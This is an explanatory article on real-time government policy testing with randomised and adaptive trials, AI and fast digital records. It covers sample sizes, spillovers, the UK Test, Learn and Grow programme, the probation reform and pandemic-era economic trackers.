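# Testing government policies in real time with AI and fine-grained digital data

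## How governments test policies, and what live data and AI change

A government tests a policy in real time when it tries several versions on different people at once, tracks the results through digital records, and adjusts the policy while the test is still running. The versions might be different letters to late taxpayers, or different timetables of meetings for jobseekers. The records, such as benefit claims, card payments or phone use, describe single people or transactions and arrive within hours or days, whereas a census or a large survey takes months or years. Artificial intelligence can predict how people will respond to a version before anyone receives it, and can assign more people to the version that is doing best once the test is running.

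Underneath all this lies a much older method, the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which version.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Test, Learn, Adapt* (Haynes, Service and colleagues, 2012), in which the British Cabinet Office's Behavioural Insights Team made the case for policy trials, uses the example of a back-to-work scheme. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a ministry opens the scheme to 2,000 jobseekers. Half of them sign up, and 40 per cent of all 2,000 find work within six months, up from 30 per cent of similar jobseekers last year. If employers were hiring more this year, and 39 per cent would have found work without the scheme, then it raised the rate by one percentage point, not the ten that a minister would announce from comparing the two years.

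An official who distrusts comparisons over time may instead compare the people who signed up with the people who did not. Of the first group 46 per cent found work, of the second 34 per cent, which looks like a gain of twelve points. This comparison is no better. Keener jobseekers are likelier to sign up, and 44 per cent of those who did would have found work anyway. The scheme added two points. Statisticians call the other ten selection bias, and the sum behind it is general. Write Y(1) for a person's result with the scheme and Y(0) for the same person's result without it:

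takers' average Y(1) − non-takers' average Y(0) = (takers' average Y(1) − takers' average Y(0)) + (takers' average Y(0) − non-takers' average Y(0))

In numbers, 46 − 34 = (46 − 44) + (44 − 34). Nobody can observe the 44, which is what the figure would have been without the scheme, because the same person can't be both in and out of the scheme over the same six months.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. The ministry gives the scheme to 1,000 of the 2,000, and the other 1,000, the control group, get the existing help. Both groups face the same economy, and chance spreads the keen jobseekers about evenly between them, so the last bracket in the sum is zero apart from chance differences. The difference between the two groups' results then estimates the average effect, or how much the scheme changes the result for the average person in the trial. Here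 the ministry should expect about 41 per cent against 39. The scheme can harm some people even if the average effect is positive, and the estimate holds only for the sort of people in the trial.

With 1,000 people in each group, the luck of the draw typically moves the gap between them by about two points in either direction, as much as the scheme itself does. The ministry would need roughly 9,400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of two points. Routine digital records make large trials much easier, since a government that already collects the outcome for everyone can run one for little more than the cost of staff time.

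These errors are common in practice. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) examined a well-known case from Connecticut. After a record 324 road deaths in 1955, the governor ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. There were 284 deaths the next year, and the governor announced that the state had saved 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that governors order crackdowns after unusually bad years, which are usually followed by better ones regardless of policy. Deaths had dropped by nearly as much in two earlier years without a crackdown. Campbell still concluded that the policy had done some good, because the yearly rises stopped afterwards, but he did not accept the drop of 40 deaths as a measure of its effect.

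Using a control group can also help a government avoid paying for something useless. In 2003 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried three kinds of extra support on people claiming Incapacity Benefit, at an average cost of £1,400, and, as Haynes and colleagues report, found no benefit over the standard help. In a later trial with more than 60,000 jobseekers, the department hoped to save money by replacing fortnightly signing-on with something lighter, such as a telephone call. People took longer to find work under every alternative tested on enough people, and the department kept the fortnightly visits.

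### From reforms as experiments to the A/B test

Campbell wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, keeping or dropping programmes according to their results. He thought the obstacle was mostly political. Administrators promise that a reform will succeed, and after that they cannot risk learning that it failed; "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance", he wrote. He proposed that they stress the seriousness of the problem instead of committing to one answer. They could then try policy A for five years and, if nothing improved, move to policy B. He also listed occasions when a government could use chance without offending anyone. It can hold a lottery for something scarce, draw lots to decide which of several matched areas gets a pilot, or, when a reform has to spread gradually anyway, randomise the order and use the last areas as controls for the first. Officials still use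 all of these methods.

The United States was by then running the first large trials of a social policy. Between 1968 and 1982 the federal government tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws the payment gradually as earnings rise. According to Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the four trials ranged in size from 809 rural families in Iowa and North Carolina to 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver. Economists expected the payments to make people work less but did not know by how much. On average men cut their work by 7 per cent and women by 17 per cent, less than most earlier estimates from non-experimental data had implied.

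The results did not arrive when politicians needed them. In 1970 the Nixon administration, with a version of the policy before Congress, pressed the researchers to release early findings, which opponents dismissed as premature. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under President Carter, analysts of the Seattle and Denver data reported that marriages broke up more than 50 per cent more often among families receiving payments. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan withdrew his support for a guaranteed income, and the finding helped to defeat Carter's plan. The economist Glen Cain later reanalysed the data and found that the effect was small and inconsistent. He used all five years of the longest payments, where the original team had stressed the first three, left out childless couples, and separated the payments from a training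 programme that some families also received. Nancy Tuma, one of the original analysts, replied that the remaining differences were large and that the sample was too small to rule them out.

That episode shows the risks of both slow and fast evidence. A trial that takes a decade finishes too late to inform the decision it was meant for, but part of the damage in this case came from interpreting a long trial's results before it ended.

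The income trials also could not settle whether their limited duration made them overstate or understate the effects of a permanent policy. Harold Watts, who helped to run the first of them, told the retrospective that a three-year payment puts leisure "on sale", so families should take more of it than they would under a permanent policy. Munnell assumes the opposite, that people change their habits less for something temporary.

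In the 2010s governments returned to trials on a smaller scale. Behavioural units, the best known being the Behavioural Insights Team, tested the wording of letters and text messages, such as reminders that addressed people who owed court fines by name. They could work quickly because governments were already sending the letters and recording the payments.

Online companies had meanwhile made the same method routine. Their A/B tests are randomised trials of two or more versions of an online service, usually run on live users. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on such tests, companies like Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of them every year, sometimes with millions of users. Medical trials have the same statistical roots, as Kohavi, Tang and colleagues point out in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, but critics find them slow and expensive,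 while the cost of one more online test is approaching zero.

When results arrive quickly and cheaply, governments can run adaptive trials, which change the share of people assigned to each version as results come in. An ordinary trial keeps the shares fixed, say at half and half. In an adaptive trial, if version B leads after two weeks, the algorithm may assign it 70 per cent of the next week's claimants. One common rule, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. Fewer people then receive the worse version, but the comparison is less even.

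### The case for real-time policymaking, and the first objection

Advocates of real-time testing want governments to improve policies the way they improve websites. *Why governments need to dig deeper on digital* (Centre for Public Impact, 2016) asks why a government that can use live data to improve an online form every week can't do the same with many of its policies. It also gives a good reason for testing at home: a policy proven in one country often fails in another. It proposes letting an "appropriately bounded algorithm" improve official letters, since the state sends so many and people are slow at improving them. It excludes fields such as education, where effects take years to appear, and suggests unemployment counselling as a better candidate.

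More recent versions of the argument cover the whole policy cycle. Governments usually design a policy, carry it out, and evaluate it years later, often too late to matter. In *Tools for agility* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes a faster alternative in which governments evaluate a policy while it runs and adjust it based on the results. The OECD considers this approach suited to crises and new technologies, and the slower cycle, which lets businesses and households plan, better suited to predictable conditions.

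Sceptics first argue that most policies cannot be tested the way websites are. In *The Limits of Policy Analytics*, Longo and Dobell (2018) argue that few policies can be changed slightly and produce an immediately detectable response, and that many act over years, indirectly, and across several parts of society. They accept A/B tests for government websites and see real promise in local services whose workings officials understand well. For problems such as poverty or climate change, however, people usually disagree about the goal itself, and data cannot settle which goal to choose. They recall that in 1973 *Business Week* promised economists a "mathematical supertool" that would pick the right policy and its dose within a few years. The Canadian minister C. M. Drury replied that he was not ready to replace his public servants with it.

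The two camps are closer than they sound, but they still disagree about the middle ground, including the benefit system. Officials can test some parts of a benefit much as a company tests a website, by varying the claim form, the payment day or the frequency of appointments and seeing the results in weeks or months. The amount of the benefit is harder to test. The American trials paid families for three to five years, and experts still disagreed about what a permanent payment would do. A trial also cannot easily show what happens once everybody has the policy. If every poor household received a guaranteed income, employers might change wages, but a trial of a few thousand families scattered through the labour market would not reveal this.

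### Government practice in 2026

Britain has gone furthest in adopting the vocabulary of policy testing. Its government uses "test and learn" to mean developing a policy through small structured tests before a full evaluation. The Test, Learn and Grow programme, announced in October 2024, began work in 2025 with ten local authorities and is due to last three years. In its *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), published in October, the Cabinet Office asks teams to start with the simplest version of an idea and to define success before testing begins. The five principles in the introduction do not include using a control group. The playbook divides the work into five phases, and the Cabinet Office will write the guidance on the last, scaling up, when the programme reaches it.

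The programme's results so far come mostly from before-and-after comparisons. The Cabinet Office press release *Test, Learn and Grow* (2026) credits better data with cutting Liverpool's nightly costs for temporary housing by 30 per cent and saving £6 million, but it gives no comparison group. Housing prices or the number of homeless families may also have changed, so the figure has the same weakness as Connecticut's 40 lives saved. The evidence from a team in Sheffield, whose work began outside the programme, looks stronger. In twelve weeks of small tests, the team helped to quadruple the number of children applying for pre-school literacy support. Few background trends would cause so large a rise so quickly, but without a control group nobody can tell which of the team's changes caused it.

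Nick Kimber, the civil servant who directs the programme, writes in *Test, learn and grow* (2026) that only a handful of teams in central government use the approach. The Department for Education has since set up a sister unit, but in *Test, Learn and Grow, one year on* (2026), Kimber admits that changing the rules on funding has gone more slowly than he would like. He also names data-sharing as one of the most persistent obstacles, and real-time testing depends on it more than any other kind of trial does.

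AI has played a small part in testing policies so far. The OECD reports in *Policy evaluation* that most uses of AI for evaluating policy are still experimental. Its examples are reviews of past work. Norway's audit office used machine learning to sort more than 300,000 police cases when it reviewed the national effort against cybercrime, and the World Bank searched 392 project reports for patterns of success and failure. Neither tested a policy by assigning people to different versions of it. In *AI in policy evaluation*, the OECD describes evaluation in almost real time as a longer-term possibility. Better models alone will not remove the barriers it lists, which are poor data, missing infrastructure and evaluators without training in AI.

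### The steps of a live trial

Haynes and colleagues set out nine steps for an ordinary trial, from choosing the versions to compare through to adapting the policy and starting again. A live trial keeps that order, but officials have more to settle before it starts and more to answer for afterwards:

1. Decide whether the policy can be tried live at all, and on which people.
2. Choose the data and the outcome. A quick record, such as the end of a benefit claim, often has to stand in for a slower result, such as a lasting job.
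3. Secure legal authority to treat people differently and to use their records, and win public consent.
4. Use AI models to predict which versions are worth trying.
5. Assign people to versions by chance, and fix in advance how far an algorithm may change the shares.
6. Decide whether different people should get different versions.
7. Estimate the effects, allowing for unequal shares and for conditions that changed during the trial.
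8. Extend the chosen version to everyone, and check that it still works.
9. Answer to courts, legislators and the public for a policy that kept changing while it ran.

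## Deciding which policies can be tried live, and on whom

A policy suits a live trial if officials can apply it to some people and not to others, withdraw it if it does harm, see results within weeks or months, and reach enough people to tell a real effect from chance. Few policies fully meet all four conditions. Many that fall short on one can still be tried in an altered form, but some can't be redesigned to suit a live trial.

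### The four conditions

The first condition for a live trial is that some people go without the policy, because otherwise there is no control group. A tax office can send one letter to half of its late payers and another to the rest, but a central bank sets a single interest rate for the whole economy, which leaves no one to compare against.

In most live trials some people get a worse version of the policy, so the government must be able to withdraw it. If a new letter puts people off paying their tax, the tax office can stop sending it, having lost a few weeks of revenue. A policy is harder to withdraw once people have planned around it, as when a family moves to a more expensive flat because its housing benefit has gone up, or once the government has dismantled whatever the policy replaced.

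The faster results appear, the more often officials can adjust a policy. If people pay within three weeks of a letter, the tax office can run a dozen rounds of testing in a year. But when results take two years, the algorithm in an adaptive trial must assign two years' worth of people before it has any results to adapt to.

Here are six policies, from the easiest to try live to the hardest:

| Policy | Can some get it and not others? | Can the government withdraw it? | When do results show? | Are there enough people? |
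|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a tax reminder letter | Yes, person by person | Yes, at the next mailing | Weeks | Yes |
| How often jobseekers meet an adviser | Yes, person by person | Yes, at the next meeting | Months | Yes |
| Intensive job coaching | Yes, but the coached compete with others for jobs | Yes, when the contracts end | Months | Across a large region |
| A rehabilitation course for offenders | Yes, by person or by prison | Yes | Two years or more for reoffending | Across many prisons |
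| The amount of a benefit | Yes, if the law allows | Only with hardship | Months for spending, years for work | Yes, at a high cost |
| The national interest rate | No | Yes, at the next decision | A year or more | One economy, so one case |

The letter and the meetings are ready for a live trial. Coaching is nearly ready, but competition between jobseekers can make its results badly misleading. Officials can run a randomised trial of the rehabilitation course, but not an adaptive one that aims to reduce reoffending. Testing the amount of a benefit calls for a long trial with a fixed share of people on each amount, like the American income experiments. Nobody can run a trial of the interest rate, so economists study past changes instead.

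British official guidance sets similar limits. *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the Treasury's handbook on evaluation, recommends the approach where a problem is complex, several remedies look plausible, and conditions differ from place to place. It describes the approach as less useful where officials already understand the solution or must follow a fixed sequence, such as in infrastructure and statutory systems. A railway, for example, needs a complete design before anyone lays track. Where outcomes take months or years, the guidance advises teams to test for early changes in behaviour instead. Teams must then find an early change that reliably predicts the later outcome.

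Benefits and taxes are statutory systems with some of the best live records in government. Excluding statutory systems from live trials makes sense for the rules that Parliament fixes, such as who may claim, but not for the forms, reminders and meetings that Parliament usually leaves to officials.

A large policy that fails the conditions may therefore contain parts that meet them. Voisey and colleagues consider A/B tests suited to single features of a service rather than whole programmes. To choose the feature, they have teams list the assumptions behind a policy, then rate how much its success depends on each one and how good the evidence for each is. Teams then test the assumptions that matter most and have the least evidence.

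The Ministry of Justice did this when it wanted prisoners to work a 35-hour week. The biggest doubt was whether a prison could run such a week safely, so the team tried it for one week in one workshop, with packed lunches so that the prisoners could stay all day. Lunch came earlier than planned, there were too few staff to escort people to healthcare appointments and legal visits, and attendance fell as the week went on. The team then spent three months working on these problems with prison staff. A test of whether something can be done needs no control group, but finding out whether a longer working week reduces reoffending would take a comparison and several years.

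### A reform without a pilot

The same ministry had earlier skipped this kind of sorting when it reformed probation in England and Wales, a far larger change. Probation officers supervise offenders in the community, either after prison or instead of it. The ministry's Transforming Rehabilitation programme, begun in 2013, replaced 35 public probation trusts with a national public service for high-risk offenders and 21 companies for everyone else. In February 2015 the ministry handed the companies to eight mostly private suppliers. The contracts were to run until 2021–22 and cost up to £3.7 billion, with part of the payment depending on whether reoffending fell.

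The ministry could have tried the reform in some areas first, and it had planned pilots. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) that the ministry abandoned the pilots in the community and cut short two in prisons, partly because ministers wanted to get on with choosing suppliers. The charity Clinks (2019) reported that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, later criticised the rush to sign contracts before the 2015 general election.

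The reform failed the condition on speed. Data on proven reoffending takes two years to become available, so the first annual figures under the contracts came out in January 2018, almost three years after the suppliers took over. Even then the ministry, which was paying for results, could not tell what the suppliers had contributed, because housing, work and treatment for addiction also affect whether someone reoffends, and no area had kept the old system for comparison.

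Other problems appeared much sooner. The ministry had modelled a 2 per cent fall in the volume of paid work, but two years into the contracts the volume was between 16 and 48 per cent lower than expected. It had assumed that 20 per cent of the companies' costs were fixed, but the companies later reported 77 per cent. They could not cut their costs as their income fell, and by March 2018 they expected to lose £294 million between them. The auditors had pointed out the low volumes in April 2016. A one-year pilot in a few areas would probably have exposed the errors about volumes and costs before the ministry signed contracts for the whole country, though it would have produced almost no evidence about reoffending.

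Withdrawal was expensive because the trusts no longer existed. In July 2018 the government announced that it would end the contracts 14 months early. It paid at least £467 million extra, first to keep the companies going and then to end the contracts.

The effect on crime remains unknown. Between 2011 and March 2017 the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points, but those who did reoffend committed 22 per cent more offences each. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science at 10 Downing Street, cites the 22 per cent rise as evidence of failure. It is weak evidence, because the comparison starts more than three years before the suppliers took over and the 2.5-point figure includes offenders whom probation never supervised. She makes a stronger case when she blames the lack of an early signal. The ministry did get early signals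 about money and workload, but they came from everywhere at once, when stopping had already become expensive.

A government that gives a policy to everyone on the same day permanently loses its control group. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which includes the *Test and Learn* annex, advises officials to ask before a policy starts whether they can pilot it and whether they can introduce it in a way that lets them learn more. Voisey and colleagues suggest introducing a policy in phases, in random order if possible, as Campbell advised in 1969.

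The prison and probation service has since taken that slower route with Building Choices, a course that teaches offenders skills for avoiding crime. It began in three prisons and two probation regions, where staff found that more people dropped out in the community than in prison. A randomised trial is now measuring short-term results such as impulse control and motivation. Researchers will look at reoffending as the programme expands.

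### How many people a trial needs

Even when a policy meets the other conditions, a trial can be too small to find anything. Suppose that each version goes to n people and that a share p of them respond, for instance by paying on time. Luck alone then moves the gap between two versions by about √(2p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. By convention, a trial detects an effect if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only one time in twenty when the versions are equally good. To clear that bar four times out of five, the true effect d must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

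n per version = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

The exact multiplier is 15.7, so the rounded formula gives 9,600 people per group instead of 9,400 for the back-to-work scheme, with its two-point effect.

If 17.5 per cent of people currently respond to a letter, 16p(1 − p) is 2.31. To detect a gain of 1.4 percentage points from a new wording, the trial needs 2.31/0.014², or about 11,800 people per version. To detect a gain of 8.7 points, it needs about 300. The average gain was 1.4 points in a large set of trials by American behavioural units, and 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals. If an official plans for 8.7 points and the real gain is 1.4, the trial will be about forty times too small.

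The formula also determines how long a live trial must last. If a benefit gets 1,000 new claims a week, a trial of two versions can enrol 500 people a week in each and reach 11,800 per version in about 24 weeks. A trial of four versions needs 47 weeks. Fast records don't help much if people enter the trial slowly. Enrolling enough people is harder in small places. The Cabinet Office's playbook describes a Liverpool project to reduce respiratory illness in young children, where the team wondered whether to refer families to one powerful service, such as housing support, or to several. The city could test this in a trial with two versions, but it is unlikely to have enough such families to detect a small difference.

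Officials have to assume a value for the effect size d before they know it, and many take it from a small pilot. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, show why this goes wrong with the example of a medical pilot of 200 people, in which 94 per cent of the treated group and 90 per cent of the control group survive. The estimated effect is four points, but the standard error is also four points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of four points to a gain of twelve. If the researchers plan for four points and the true effect is one, they need 16 times the sample they calculated, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

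Their alternative is to start from the effect on someone for whom the policy works as intended and scale it down. If effects range from zero up to that figure, the average is about half of it. The planner then allows for people the policy doesn't affect at all, perhaps half of everyone for a direct service and nine in ten for something most people ignore, like advertising. The starting figure is therefore divided by four in the first case and by twenty in the second. By this reckoning, a letter that would make an attentive reader 28 percentage points more likely to pay raises the average by 1.4 points. The proportions are rough defaults, but they adjust the estimate in the right direction, since most planners expect too large an effect.

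### Why differences between groups need far more people

Ministers usually want to know whether a policy works and for whom, but the second question is much harder to answer. Suppose the letter adds 1.4 points on average, 1.75 for women and 1.05 for men, in a trial with equal numbers of each. The difference is 0.7 points, half the average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why detecting that difference would take a trial 16 times as large as one that could detect the average effect.

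Women make up half of the people in the trial, so the effect among women has a standard error √2 times that of the overall effect. The same is true for men. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, so the difference between women and men has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The difference is also half as large as the overall effect, which makes its ratio to its standard error a quarter of the overall effect's. Detecting it as reliably therefore takes 4², or 16, times as many people. For the letter, this means about 189,000 per version instead of 11,800.

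A trial with the smaller sample has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the difference between women and men. Any difference it does detect is almost certainly due in part to luck, and Gelman calculates that the statistically significant estimates from such trials are on average more than three times too large. So an official who searches a trial of normal size for the groups that responded best will tend to find differences that are mostly noise.

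The factor of 16 applies only if the difference is half the average effect. If the letter works three times as well for women as for men, four times the original sample is enough. If it works only for women, the original sample is enough. Governments with national records can sometimes test each version on 189,000 people, but few other organisations can.

### When one person's job is another's loss

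The calculations so far assume that a version affects only the people who get it. Often it also affects others, which biases the comparison with the control group, and adding more people to the trial doesn't fix this.

Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 jobseekers, and the ministry coaches half of the jobseekers, chosen at random. The coached group gets 60 of the jobs and the other group gets 40, so the measured gain is 20 percentage points. But without coaching, half of the 200 would have found work. Coaching raised one group's chances by 10 points and lowered the other's by 10. If the minister pays for coaching nationwide because of this result, still only 100 people in this town will find work.

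The trial measured the advantage of being coached when others are not, but the minister wanted to know what happens when everyone is coached. A spillover is an effect of the version one person receives on other people's results, and it can make a trial overstate or understate what a policy does. If a taxpayer who gets a good reminder mentions it to a neighbour in the control group, and the neighbour pays too, the trial will understate the reminder's effect. The usual warning sign is that people are competing for something scarce, such as jobs, social housing, school places or hospital appointments.

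In the invented town the number of jobs is fixed. In practice, employers may hire more people when good applicants become easier to find, so coaching may create some jobs as well as reallocating others. The best-known evidence on how many jobs it creates comes from France.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested a programme in which private agencies coached graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The agencies earned between €1,600 and €2,100 for each person who found a lasting job and kept it for six months. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones, and within each group randomly assigned each area a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered coaching: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would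 get the offer. The areas with no coaching show what happens when nobody gets the programme, which an ordinary trial can't show.

Eight months later, unemployed graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job, meaning a contract of at least six months, than graduates without one in the same areas. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no coaching. An ordinary trial would not have measured this second difference, so the programme would have looked successful. The offer raised people's chances of having a stable job by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme, and by twelve months even the gap within areas had disappeared.

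Crépon and colleagues also estimated the net effect for every 1,000 people who took up the coaching. Thirty-six of them found stable work within eight months because of it, but among the roughly 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who were not coached, 48 missed out on a stable job as a result. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, since the estimates are also compatible with no change. If they had ignored these spillovers, they would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs and concluded that every €100,000 of extra spending got 9.7 more people into work within eight months.

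The evidence for displacement is good but not overwhelming. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5. It came from men, with no clear loss among women, and the researchers could not explain why. Displacement should also grow as the share of people with an offer rises, but they could not detect this. The share may have varied too little for them to see an effect. Eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young jobseekers, so moving from an area where 25 per cent of these graduates had an offer to one where 75 per cent did changed the share of young jobseekers with an offer by less than ten points.

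In areas with high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, graduates who were not offered job coaching were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job, while elsewhere the researchers found no clear loss. This pattern is stronger evidence that coached graduates took jobs from others, since economic theory predicts larger losses where jobs are scarce and people compete hardest for them. Unfortunately, governments are keenest to expand job coaching during recessions. The French result also casts some doubt on older trials, such as the British trial of fortnightly signing-on, where part of the control group's lead may have come from taking jobs that the others would have got.

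### Trials on whole towns, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a cluster trial, which assigns whole towns at random so that people who compete with each other all get the same version. This requires a much larger sample, because people in one town share an economy and their results move together. If a big employer closes, hundreds of people do worse at once, and each additional person's result adds little information.

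Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between towns. If each town has 200 people in the trial and ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 11,800 people per version then become roughly 59,000, in 294 towns. Adding people in the same towns soon stops helping, because the trial needs at least 11,800 × 0.02, or 236, towns per version however many people each town contributes.

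That floor would have mattered for probation. The ministry expected the companies to cut reoffending by 3.7 points. If about half of offenders reoffend, the formula gives only 2,900 people per version, a tiny part of the 257,000 whom the probation services supervised in 2018. But the reform changed whole organisations, so officials would have had to randomise areas instead of individuals. With a ρ of just 0.01, they would have needed at least 29 areas on each side, and the country had only 35 trusts. Past records can reduce the number of areas needed, because comparing each area's results with its own earlier ones removes much of the lasting difference between areas. Even so, a perfectly run rollout in random order might have missed an effect as large as the one the ministry promised.

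Crépon and colleagues varied the treated share from area to area. This method gives more information than a plain cluster trial because it measures both the gain to the treated and the loss to their neighbours, and in principle it shows how the loss grows with the size of the programme. But it also leaves fewer areas in each group. In their French trial, which had 47 areas at each of five shares, they could detect displacement only by pooling all the areas that had any coaching.

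Another method, the switchback trial, turns a policy on and off across a whole area in random order, so that each area serves as its own control. Ride-hailing companies test prices this way because riders in the same city compete for the same drivers, and a city could do the same with parking charges. Each period counts as one observation, so a council that picks the charge at random every week for a year has 52, however many cars park. It may also have to discard data from the first days of each week, while drivers get used to the new price.

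A switchback works only if the effect fades soon after the policy stops. That rules it out for job coaching, because someone who finds work in a month with coaching still has the job in the next month without it, and the vacancy is still filled. Cluster trials and trials that vary the treated share can't capture effects that cross area boundaries. The French team checked for such effects as far as it could. Only 17 per cent of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, and the results held up when the team excluded the one region where a single large city dominated and areas with and without coaching lay side by side. But comparing towns would not reveal a change in wages across the whole country.

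### Choosing the people

The trial should include the people who would get the policy if it went national, and officials should randomly assign them before anyone volunteers. In France, the agencies invited people after random assignment, and only 35 per cent enrolled. Crépon and colleagues still compared everyone who received an offer with the control group in their main analysis, because comparing only those who enrolled would bring back selection bias.

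Low take-up, however, means that a trial needs more people. If coaching adds five points for those who enrol and only 35 per cent do, the average effect among everyone offered it is 1.75 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial needs about eight times as many people (1/0.35²) as it would if everyone enrolled.

Take-up in France was low partly because the researchers drew names from the unemployment register, which the employment agency did not update in real time. Of those who answered the survey, 45 per cent said they already had a job on the day of the draw. Among people who received an offer, 25 per cent of those already working enrolled, against 43 per cent of the rest. Across the whole sample, the offer raised the chance of a fixed-term contract of at least six months by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.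 Among people who had not been working, it raised the chance by a statistically significant 1.7 points. The researchers wrote that with better data they would have left people in work out of the draw. Matching the register to employers' monthly payroll reports would have identified most of them in advance.

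## Choosing the data and the outcome to aim at

A live trial relies on digital records to find people, see what happens to them and, if it is adaptive, decide who gets which version of the policy next week. Any of these records can be as out of date as the French unemployment register, so officials have to ask how late each source's data arrive, as well as whom they miss and who controls them.

### What each kind of record covers

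| Source | Usual delay | Whom it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Days | People who never claim, and people who have stopped | Government |
| Tax and payroll records | Days or weeks for employees, a year or more for the self-employed | Cash and informal work | Government and payroll companies |
| Card payments | Days | People who pay in cash, and customers of other card companies | Banks and card processors |
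| Phone records | Hours or days | People without a phone, or who borrow one | Mobile operators |
| Sensors, such as ticket gates and traffic counters | Hours | People who take another route; a counter rarely identifies anyone | Transport authorities, cities, some companies |
| Platform logs, such as web searches, job adverts and restaurant bookings | Hours or days | Everyone who does not use the platform | Technology companies |

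Besides being fast, a government's own records identify individuals, so officials can look up which version of a policy a claimant received and whether that claimant later appeared on a payroll. Companies usually release card, phone and platform data only as totals for an area or a group, partly because of privacy law. Officials can use totals to compare towns, but not two neighbours on different versions, so this data suits cluster trials, which assign whole areas or groups to each version.

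Private records can still be much faster than official statistics. In March 2020 American employers began laying people off by the million, but the official jobs report in early April covered only the week of 12 March and missed the collapse. *Lessons Learned from the Use of Nontraditional Data during COVID-19* (Cajner, Feiveson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tracked the layoffs using weekly records from ADP, a large payroll company, which arrived about a week late. These records pointed to 18 million jobs lost by 4 April, while the official figures did not show the losses until 8 May.

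Most fine-grained digital data are by-products of business, as Cajner and colleagues stress, and were not designed to represent the population. Even a government's own fast records can mislead for this reason. In 2020, new claims for unemployment insurance were reported weekly with almost no delay, but they overstated the number of jobs lost.

An outside owner can also restrict the data or stop supplying them. Only policymakers inside the Federal Reserve system had continuing access to the ADP series. The Dallas Fed's *Economic Data* page lists a mobility index based on mobile-device data that ended in March 2021 and a weekly estimate of Texas employment that ended that August. A two-year trial using either as its outcome could have lost it halfway through. Governments can also struggle to use data they own. GIZ's *Data & AI for Policy Innovation* (2026) surveyed 18 people from the data labs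 of German federal ministries. About half named data quality and availability as obstacles, and nearly all named legal uncertainty and a lack of skills.

### What a live picture of the economy can show

The research group Opportunity Insights made this sort of data public through its Economic Tracker. *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (Chetty, Friedman and Stepner, 2020) describes how the group combined records from card processors, payroll firms and other companies into daily and weekly series on spending, jobs and business revenue. The series cover counties, industries and income groups, and they usually appear within a week of the transactions. To protect the companies and their customers, the group publishes only changes since January 2020 and hides small groups.

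The tracker's best result concerned the cheques that the federal government sent to households during the pandemic. The cheques of April 2020 raised spending at every income level. Three weeks after the next round, in January 2021, the team reported that people in poorer areas were still spending a large part of the money, while those in the richest quarter of postal areas had spent almost none. Participants in the debate over a third round cited this finding, and the final law set a lower income limit than the first proposals. When the third cheques went out in March, spending again rose in poorer areas and hardly changed in rich ones. Estimates from earlier recessions had suggested that income would make little difference to how much of the money people spent.

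The team had no control group, but the money reached households within a few days, so a sudden jump in spending just then had few other explanations. With most policies, timing is weaker evidence. Spending collapsed in March 2020, when American states ordered businesses to close, but hotel occupancy and restaurant reservations were already falling at the start of the month, and the first state-wide order came on 19 March. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the orders had only a modest effect, though a chart of spending marked with their dates would seem to show that they caused the collapse. Well-off people, who cut their spending most, seem to have stayed at home mainly out of fear of the virus.

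Officials can use live data to see quickly what happened, but more frequent records of the same people under the same policy do not show what would have happened without it. Friedman therefore went too far in saying at the tracker's launch, as Opportunity Insights reported, that policymakers could use it to learn "whether their policies are having the desired effects".

Random assignment fills the gap, and it also makes a trial tolerant of poor records. If card data miss a fifth of all spending in both groups, the measured difference will be a fifth too small, but no difference will appear where none exists. The records can mislead, however, when a version changes what they capture. For example, if a new reminder persuades people to pay their tax online instead of by post, the log of online payments will show a gain even if no more people pay.

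Comparisons between places have no such protection. In May 2021 the OSUN Economic Democracy Initiative noted in *When Big Data Falls Short* (2021) that the tracker showed private employment in Florida more than 16 per cent above its January 2020 level, while official figures put it well below. The tracker's national series was down 7.1 per cent, but in its state series only three states and Washington, D.C. were below their starting point. None of those states was down by more than 4.7 per cent, so averaging them could not produce the national fall.

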